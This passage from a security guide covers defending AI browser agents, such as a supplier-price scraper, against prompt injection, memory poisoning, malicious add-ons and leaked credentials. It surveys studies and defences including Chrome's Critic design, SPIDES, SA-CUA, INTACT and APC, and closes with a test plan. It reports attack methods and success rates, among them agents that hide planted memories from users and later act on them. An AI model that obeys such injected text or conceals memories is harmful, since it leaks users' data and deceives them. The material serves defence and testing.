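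Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the whole conversation. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. While the list is empty, the agent can send requests anywhere. Once it contains one origin, the agent can send requests only to that origin. If it contains two or more, the agent can't send any, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model. This rule would have stopped the bolt supplier from collecting the rival's price, since the agent could not have opened the rival's portal after reading the notice.

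The rule doesn't stop theft within one site, because the attacker's message and the victim's data have the same origin. In another demonstration, the researchers sent an Instagram user a direct message containing an injection. When the user asked for a summary of the message, the agent collected contact names or parts of other messages, which it could send back through Instagram's chat. The price company faces this risk on any portal where other customers can write, so it needs a read-only account as well as a separate session.

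Trail of Bits does not name the products because their vendors declined to coordinate disclosure. Readers therefore can't check whether a particular browser still has these faults.

### Logged-out modes

A browser can also run its agent in a session without the user's cookies. Trail of Bits recommends this as a short-term measure and suggests that users log in again in that session when a task requires it. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Atlas in Agent Mode saw personalised pages only when logged in, while the other browsers' agents saw them as the user would.

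A logged-out agent can't read the user's email or empty a shopping account, but an injection can still make it give false answers or leak whatever the user has told it. The agent may also reach internal company pages that don't require a login. An attacker can also log the agent in to an account the attacker controls. Trail of Bits made a web page containing a sign-in link for its own account, and an agent asked to summarise the page opened the link. A user who didn't notice could then have entered private information into that account.

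The mode also stops protecting an account once the user logs in to it. If the user logs in to the bolt supplier's portal in the separate session, the agent has that account's rights until the session ends. The agent still has considerably fewer rights than it would in an employee's everyday browser, provided the user doesn't log in to a second site in the same session.

### Filling in passwords outside the model's view

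Some browsers can log an agent in without showing the model the password. Chrome asks the user before it signs in to a site through Google Password Manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*).

Having the browser fill in the password, like using a credential broker, protects the password but not the account. The password is safe only if the model can't read the field the browser fills in. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some agents could read input that the browser masks on the screen, such as passwords. A second login step may not help if the agent can complete it. SC Media reports that Zenity's researchers had the Claude extension wait for one-time codes to arrive by email.

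After a login, the browser also holds a session cookie. An attacker who controls the whole browsing process, not just its model, can copy the cookie and use it elsewhere until it expires. The company can shorten this period by logging out at the end of each run, which cancels the cookie on most sites.

### Chrome's design

Password filling is one part of a larger design that Parker, of Chrome's security team, published in December 2025. Suppose an employee asks Gemini to put 500 bolts in the basket on a supplier's portal. As Parker describes the design, Chrome does the following:

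1. A planning model reads the page and proposes an action, such as clicking "Add to basket". Google has trained this model to resist known attacks, but assumes that a hostile page can still mislead it.
2. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the employee's request. It sees a description of the action but no unfiltered page content. If it rejects the action, the planner tries again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the employee.
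3. A gating function, which also sees no untrusted page content, decides which origins are relevant to the task. The agent may read some origins and may both read and act on others. Chrome doesn't show the model frames from any other origin.
4. When the planner wants to open a new origin, a variant of the Critic checks its relevance first. Fixed code also restricts addresses that the model has written to known public ones, to prevent leaks.
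5. Chrome asks the employee before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a stored password. It also tries to ask before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions.

A separate classifier looks for injections on every page while the agent works.

The limits on origins would make it much harder for the bolt supplier to steal the rival's price, since the rival's portal is irrelevant to an order for bolts. But they depend on a model to judge which origins are relevant, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how well that judgement withstands malicious input. The Critic may also be misled. It never reads the hostile page, but the planner whose actions it checks does, so it may approve a harmful action that looks like part of the task.

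Google's first version was also simpler than the full design, since it tracked only the origins where the agent was allowed to act. This may be why, about two months later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found the agent reading frames from other origins.

Chrome did best of the five products in Zenity's tests, and according to SC Media, Google was the only vendor to fix every flaw Zenity reported. But the deleted servers show that layered checks can let a very destructive action through. The confirmation requests also make the design unsuitable for a nightly job.

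### SPIDES and labels on parts of a page

In October 2026, researchers described three systems that try to limit what a misled agent can do, whichever model it uses. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that the same-origin policy draws the boundary in the wrong place for agents. In one test, an attacker's message on a social network told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the public profile. SOPGuard, which applies the same-origin policy to agents, allowed this in all 25 runs because the data never left the site. When the task was a legitimate price comparison across two sites, SOPGuard interrupted the user in every run.

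SPIDES instead labels individual parts of a page. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators mark which parts of their pages are trustworthy and which origins may receive the private parts. For example, a shop would mark a customer review as untrusted and a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. Everything on an unlisted site counts as untrusted and public.

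The program around the model keeps one label for everything the model has seen. The label records whether any of it was untrusted and the set *R* of readers who may receive all of it. At the start, nothing is untrusted and *R* includes everyone. If showing the model part of a page would make the label stricter, SPIDES shows an opaque reference instead. The model can have a quarantined model process the hidden text, or request to see it. If it requests text with reader set *R*₁, *R* becomes *R* ∩ *R*₁, the readers in both sets, and never grows.

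The label then determines what the agent may do:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reading the page | Always allowed |
| Clicking, opening a page or submitting a form on a trusted site | Allowed if nothing untrusted influenced the action |
| The same actions on an untrusted site, or typing without submitting on any site | Allowed if nothing untrusted influenced the action, or if the destination may receive all the data involved |
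| Running code in the page | Always blocked |

SPIDES asks the user to approve clicks, submissions and typing that break these rules. The rule for trusted sites is stricter because the researchers assume that users have accounts only there. In the recovery email attack, an agent that had read the hostile message could type the address into the profile, because the site already had that address, but it could not click "Save changes" without the user's approval.

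The researchers built 28 linked websites with 56 legitimate tasks and 56 attacks. They tested five models, and when an injected instruction reached a model, they replaced its reply with the actions the attacker wanted. No attack succeeded against SPIDES. Between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, and between 4.6% and 6.8% against UCM, an earlier system that hides text written by a site's users.

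SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the honest tasks. Its highest rate was with GPT-5.6 Sol, with which the undefended agent completed about 91%. With Claude Opus 5.5 it did better than the undefended agent, partly because the provider's safety filters blocked some runs in which the model could see credentials.

SPIDES averaged 1.84 approval requests per completed task. The tests assumed that the user recognised every unsafe request, so a tired user would do worse. The larger obstacle is that website operators have to add the labels. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for blind users, but a supplier has little reason to add labels for its customers' agents.

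### Hiding most of the screen

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes SA-CUA, a system that doesn't need operators' labels. It is for agents that look at screenshots and use a mouse and keyboard, so it also works outside the browser. It uses the dual LLM pattern. The quarantined model sees the whole screen, but the planning model's screenshot starts with all page content masked. Fixed rules then uncover the parts that only the site's operator can change, such as menus and buttons. A language model writes these rules from the structure of the page without seeing its text. The agent can't click or type in a region that is still masked.

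Many tasks need a value from a masked region. For example, a user might ask for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the quarantined model might find the name `termcolor` in a forum post. SA-CUA lets the planner use the name only after a check called endorsement. A component that hasn't seen the name works out the expected answer from trusted sources, which can include the planner's existing knowledge, and ordinary code compares the two. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get a name of their own choosing accepted.

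The researchers compared SA-CUA with an undefended agent and a version of CaMeL for computer use. These are the results with the model Qwen3.8-27B as planner:

| Test | Attack success, undefended | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Tasks completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection irrelevant to the task | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| Injection presented as a step of the task | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
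| False value in place of the right one | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary computer tasks, no attack | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary web tasks, no attack | – | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL or SA-CUA. SA-CUA kept much more of the agent's usefulness under attack than CaMeL did, but it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent, probably in part because its masking was too cautious. On 160 hand-labelled screens, the masking rules revealed none of the untrusted free text but left at least 60% of the trusted elements hidden. SA-CUA also used 4.2 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, even with caching.

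Some values can't be checked against an independent source. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets a condition only the seller's page can confirm. A supplier's current price poses a similar problem. SA-CUA can show the planner a bare price without endorsement, but it can't confirm that the price is correct. It also doesn't protect confidential data, so an agent could still paste the company's discounts into a public post.

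### Reading one element at a time

The third system, INTACT, shows the model one element of the page at a time, such as a link, a button or a paragraph. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) argues that an injection usually has to make the agent act on some other element, because the attacker's own text can't do anything by itself. A paragraph can't place an order, but it can persuade an agent that also sees the "Buy" button to click it. The model therefore decides whether the task needs an element without seeing any other element's text, only a short log of the operations chosen so far. The surrounding program allows an action only if that kind of element supports it, and asks the user before acting on anything a third party has added.

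INTACT therefore has to know who added each element, which can't always be determined from the origin. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a site's own code has the same origin as the advertising and analytics scripts it loads. Iqbal recorded which script created or changed each element on the front pages of 1,270 popular websites. On average, third parties were responsible for 22.7% of a page's elements, but the browser attributed only 10.0% to them. This also leaves a gap in Chrome's design, which can hide an advertisement loaded in a frame from an unrelated origin but not one that an advertiser's script writes directly into the page.

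Iqbal then placed attacks on 1,091 of these pages. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks got past the planning model, compared with 73.1% for an ordinary planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planning model could at most produce a request for the user's consent. Showing the model one element at a time disrupted 3.7% of tasks. The tests covered single pages, so they don't show how INTACT would handle an attack spread over several pages.

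SPIDES, SA-CUA and INTACT protect against reviewers, advertisers and other users, but assume that the owner of a site where the agent has an account is honest. In the supplier job, however, the portal's owner is the main suspect. If the company listed the bolt supplier's portal as trusted in SPIDES, the supplier could label its own notice as trustworthy. The company would still need a separate session for each portal and a production process that treats every price as possibly false.

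### Whether agents should use logged-in browsers at all

Some experts think the whole practice is a mistake. SC Media reports that the research firm Gartner warned against AI browsers in December 2025, and that OpenAI has since announced it is retiring Atlas. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a very small failure rate is unacceptable for agents with access to email, banking or company accounts. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise users to be cautious, especially with Claude for Chrome, which can insert its own code into web pages. The University of Washington's news release on their study says these browsers aren't ready yet, though they may be in time.

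The argument for controlled use is that many sites offer no API, so without an agent, an employee often has to copy numbers by hand. Products also differ widely. Chrome has published a detailed design and asks for approval before sensitive steps. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that Comet proceeds without such approvals once it has started, and found no third-party safety testing of it.

The critics are right that agents should not use an employee's everyday browser. It is logged in to email, the company's systems and perhaps a bank, and no current defence makes it safe to expose an agent with all that access to text written by strangers. Their argument is much weaker against a browser logged in only to one supplier's portal with a read-only account, because a failure there would do little harm. A company can reasonably ban the first and allow the second.

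An employee who wants an agent's help with a portal during the day could use a separate browser profile that is logged in only to that portal, and confirm each order personally. But the profile would still be on the employee's computer. Zenity took over a whole computer through Perplexity's Comet browser because Comet could read and write local files. Perplexity has since fixed that flaw. A virtual machine without the employee's files would be safer.

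## How the two sides become connected again, and how to test for it

A company can separate the two processes correctly and later reconnect them by accident, usually for a small convenience. This happens more easily once a language model runs on the production side. The nightly program that updates the price table has no model, so instructions in a supplier's text have no effect on it. But suppose the company adds a pricing assistant, an agent that helps buyers deal with rejected prices and is allowed to correct the table. If the bolt supplier's notice reaches this assistant, it can have the same effect as it had on the naive price agent.

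### Long-term memory

Many agents save notes on disk and load them at the start of later sessions. If the browsing agent and the pricing assistant share these notes, the bolt supplier can bypass the handoff. The supplier writes on its page that importers should remember that the rival's listed prices leave out a 30% surcharge, and the browsing agent saves a note. Weeks later, a buyer asks the assistant to check one of the rival's prices, and the assistant treats the note as established fact.

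Businesses already try to influence what AI assistants remember for marketing purposes. Microsoft (2026) examined 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make an assistant remember the company favourably, for example as a trusted source. The success of these attempts varied between assistants and over time. Forcepoint, a security company, lists a fake vendor and a fake approval chain among the things attackers want an agent to remember.

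Attacks on agent memory often succeed in experiments. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) hid instructions in otherwise harmless texts, images and PDFs, then had OpenClaw and Claude Code answer questions about those files. The instructions were to remember a rule, such as inviting the attacker's account to new calendar events. OpenClaw saved the rule in 73.7% of trials and Claude Code in 66.9%. In new sessions, the saved rule caused a leak in 55.5% of trials on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code. Both agents ran on DeepSeek and Qwen models, so the results may not apply to Claude Code with Anthropic's own models.

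In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a single email that plants a false memory in an agent. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the memory, didn't reveal this to the user and later acted on it. Attacks succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Claude Code's toolkit and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Hidden in Memory* reports that GPT-5.5 stored poisoned memories in up to 99.8% of cases. Across the models tested, between 60% and 89% of successful injections led to actions the attacker intended.

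One poisoned note can also affect several people. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco describes MemoryTrap, a now-fixed method of compromising Claude Code's memory in which a single poisoned entry could spread across sessions, users and subagents. Habler recommends tracking where memories come from, giving them expiry dates and requiring authorisation.

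The price company should give each side its own memory and erase the browsing agent's memory after every run. If that agent needs to know which column of a page contains the prices, an employee can put the column number in the task file. The pricing assistant's memory should accept entries only from employees and record who added each one and when, so that the company can find and delete suspect entries after an incident. A warning in the model's prompt is less reliable. Huang and colleagues found that a defensive prompt often reduced the number of poisoned entries but gave little protection once an entry was in memory.

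### Shared files and downloaded code

A shared folder can cause harm in both directions. Suppose the browsing process saves suppliers' PDF price lists in a folder that the production server also uses, so that the nightly report can include previews. The production program that creates the previews has to open those PDFs, and a malicious one could exploit a fault in the program. If the production process keeps its settings in the same folder, a hijacked browsing process can read them. A shared cache of converted documents has a similar problem, because the browsing process can replace an entry that production will later load.

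The two sides should therefore share no folders or caches. The handoff code can copy the small file of prices out of the sandbox, and an employee who wants to see the PDF can open it in an isolated browser.

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) wrote 406 attack tasks and ran them on OpenClaw and two related platforms, NemoClaw and SeClaw. They used the real agent software in fresh containers and tested five models on each platform. The overall attack success rate ranged from 20.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 on NemoClaw to 69.7% for GPT-5.4 on both OpenClaw and NemoClaw. Some tasks contain no hostile text, only an ordinary user request that leads the agent to display passwords, so these rates measure careless handling of secrets as well as hijacking.

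The researchers found that such agents keep their memory, configuration and logs in plain files, without checking the files' integrity, controlling access to them or removing secrets. In one group of tasks, an add-on changes the configuration, for example so that the agent stops asking before it runs commands, and the change applies to every later session. In another group, one agent saves a review of a project's settings, including the passwords, and a second agent working in the same folder reads them.

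SeClaw audits its memory and can restore an earlier copy, but this lowered the success rate of the attacks it was meant to stop by only about one percentage point on average. The price company should therefore prevent the browsing process from writing to production's state files. The production process can also run with a read-only configuration that only the company's deployment system may replace.

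Downloaded code can attack the production server without misleading a model. Suppose the bolt supplier publishes its prices in an unusual file format and offers a free program to convert them. If a developer installs the program on the production server, the supplier's code runs next to the database password. Niu and colleagues tested a similar trap, in which an add-on such as an image generator also collects passwords and keys from the environment variables and sends them to an attacker. In eight of the 20 tasks on NemoClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 ran the harmful code and GPT-5.4 declined. The researchers think Opus was more willing to run a program the user explicitly requested, so better instruction-following can be a disadvantage here.

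The company can run the converter in the bolt supplier's own sandbox, where there is little to steal. If production needs outside code, an employee should review it and record its cryptographic hash, a short value that changes if the file does. The production server can then refuse any other version.

### Logs and tickets

Suppose the browsing process includes the page's title in its error messages, each error opens a ticket, and the pricing assistant reads the tickets every morning. The bolt supplier can put its notice in the title and cause an error by removing the prices. The assistant then reads the notice in the company's own ticket system, where it may look like a colleague's remark.

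The browsing process should instead report a supplier number and an error code from a fixed list. An employee investigating the error can read the page's text in a separate store that no agent with production rights can open.

Logs can also expose production secrets. OpenClaw masks passwords on the screen, but Niu and colleagues found that it writes the full details of each tool call to its log. If a user later asks the agent to explain recent activity, it may read the log and repeat the passwords. On these tasks in SeClaw, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.91, on a scale from 0 (fully compromised) to 1 (fully secure). Programs should remove secrets before writing a log entry, so that safety doesn't depend on which model reads it.

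### Links opened by an employee

The nightly report might include a link to each supplier's page. If the browsing process provides those links, an attacker who hijacks it can choose where they lead. The buyer who clicks on them is logged in to the company's systems, and some badly designed internal pages change a record as soon as a logged-in user opens a particular address.

A link can also open the buyer's own AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. Most of the memory prompts Microsoft found were in such links, behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The buyer expects a summary, but the prompt also includes instructions about what the assistant should remember.

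The production process should build the report's links from its own list of supplier addresses, and the buyer should open them in an isolated browser. Microsoft also advises security teams to search email and chat for links that point to AI assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

An agent inside an employee's browser creates a further risk, even if the employee clicks nothing. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security, which found that another browser extension could forge the click that starts one of the built-in tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. The forged click could make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Buyers who can edit the price table should do so from a browser profile without an agent or unnecessary extensions.

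### Fallbacks and added rights

Some websites block requests from cloud providers' IP addresses, so a supplier's page may load in the office but not in the sandbox. A developer might then have the program retry failed pages from the production server, which puts untrusted pages back in the process that holds the database password. The supplier can trigger this retry at any time by returning an error to the sandbox.

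When a page fails to load, the company should keep the old price until it expires and report the failure, or retry from another sandbox with a different public address. It should also block the production server from opening web pages, so that a fallback that loads the page from that server fails the first time a developer tries it.

Accounts also accumulate rights through changes that each seem harmless to the person making them. One employee might let the browsing account read the price table so that the agent can skip unchanged products. Another might add the account to a group for automated jobs, which later gains access to customer orders.

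The company can keep a reviewed list of the rights each account should have and run a program every night that compares the list with each account's actual rights, including those it gets from groups. Temporary rights should have an expiry date, because people tend to forget to remove them.

### Calls that must succeed and calls that must fail

In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents had reached real systems from misconfigured test environments, which is strong evidence that isolation has to be tested. A basic test is to try both the calls each process should be able to make and the calls it should not.

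A forbidden call can fail for the wrong reason. If the browsing sandbox can't connect to the price database, the firewall may be blocking it or the database may be down. The test should therefore confirm that the production process can make the same connection at the same time. The Corvic probes included an authorised call for a similar reason. The company should also check the firewall's log for the refusal.

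To test the live system without risking real prices, the company can create a test supplier with a web page it controls and a test product that customers can't buy. It can then put hostile notices on the page and see whether they affect the real table.

These tests should run automatically after every change to a tool, account, firewall rule, software version, memory setting or model, and a failed test should block the change. They should also run on a schedule, because another team may change the network without knowing that the price job depends on it.

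Some tests need to span several sessions. Niu and colleagues planted an instruction in one session, restarted the agent and checked whether it affected the next session. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Some attacks looked like normal behaviour until a later interaction, so checks on individual steps missed them. The price company could show a hostile notice on its test page for one night, remove it, and watch the table for two weeks.

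### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a password or key that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use it suggests a leak. Niu and colleagues put marked credentials in each test workspace and searched nine output channels for them, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs. They searched for exact text, which would miss a credential that an agent had encoded before sending.

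An alarm on the credential's use avoids this problem, because a thief has to decode the credential before trying it. The price company can put a key to an empty cloud account in each supplier's sandbox and raise an alarm if anyone uses it. If each sandbox has a different key, the company can tell which one leaked. A similar key among the production process's files can reveal a leak from that side.

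The decoy keys must give access to nothing, and the company should occasionally use one to check that the alarm works. Decoys detect only credential theft, so they won't reveal false prices.

A decoy row in the price table can catch some of the other attacks. No supplier sells the product in this row, so the nightly job should never change it. If its price changes, some program or person has written outside the job's limits.

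### Assuming that the browsing model is hijacked

Putting a hostile notice on the test page is a useful check, but the result depends on the model. If the model doesn't follow the notice, the test doesn't show whether the other defences would have worked. Even many repeats can't rule out a small chance that the attack would succeed.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming the attack on the model has already succeeded. Its defence, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), is a gateway between an agent and its tools. It checks each call against the declared task, the agent's permissions and its earlier actions in the session. For example, it can let an agent read confidential documents or send external messages, but not both in one session.

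To test APC, Muruaga used four groups of tasks from AgentDojo. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, his program inserted the call the attacker wanted, whether or not the model would have made it. He ran 609 combinations of task and attack, each with and without the gateway.

| Attack | Success without APC | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out data or money | 75–100%, depending on the group | 0% |
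| Deleting or destroying something | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records, such as calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The undefended rates are below 100% partly because some attacks needed information the agent hadn't yet obtained. With APC, 18 attacks still succeeded. Fourteen used the same kind of action as the task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four used a combination of actions that Muruaga had not prohibited.

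The protection depends on how complete the list of prohibited combinations is. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, a complete list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but removing one pair from it let 39.9% succeed. APC also reduced AgentDojo task completion by 8.6 percentage points when the test simulated human approval, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval.

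Muruaga acknowledges several limits. He designed the adaptive attacks himself, and the inserted call doesn't represent an attacker who mixes hostile and legitimate actions over many steps. APC keeps a separate history for each session, so an agent could read a secret in one session and send it in the next. APC also doesn't check whether the values in a permitted call are correct, so a call with a false price could still pass.

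For a stricter test, the price company can replace the whole browsing process with a script that runs under the same account. The script tries every forbidden connection, then sends hostile files through the handoff. Whoever writes the script should know production's checks in detail, just as the attacking model in the Twin Agent experiments had the detector's prompt.

The company should measure changes to the price table as well as rejected requests, because a script that gets 1,000 files rejected and one false price accepted has still caused a loss. The company can work out the largest loss from the accepted changes and compare it with the loss it decided to tolerate, such as the €2,220 a day for one supplier in the earlier example.

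### Tests for the supplier job

These tests use the test supplier and its unsold products, and assume that production applies the 10% limit on total price changes.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Change a price on the test supplier's page by 2% | The correct new price appears in the table after the next run |
| From the browsing sandbox, try to reach the price database, the metadata service and an internal page, directly and through a redirect | Every attempt fails and appears in the firewall's or proxy's log; production can still reach the database |
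| Make the test page return an error to the sandbox | The old price stays until it expires, and the page's server receives no request from production |
| Compare the browsing account's actual rights, files and environment variables with the approved list | The only credential is the decoy key, and the account has no production rights |
| Use the decoy key from another computer | The key gives access to nothing, and an alarm identifies the sandbox it came from |
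| Show a notice asking agents to remember a false surcharge, then remove it after one night | No later session contains the notice, and neither the job nor the pricing assistant applies the surcharge during the next two weeks |
| Have the script send another supplier's part number, an unknown field, NaN as a price and an oversized file | Production rejects each file, leaves the table unchanged and copies none of the hostile text into its logs or tickets |
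| Have the script lower a confirmed €10.00 price by 10% every night for two weeks | The table accepts €9.00 on the first night, then holds every lower price for a person to review |

The company should also check that these tests can detect a fault. An engineer can introduce one on a separate copy of the system with invented data, by giving the browsing account access to the database, turning on the production retry or removing the 10% limit. If the tests still pass, the company should fix them before relying on them.
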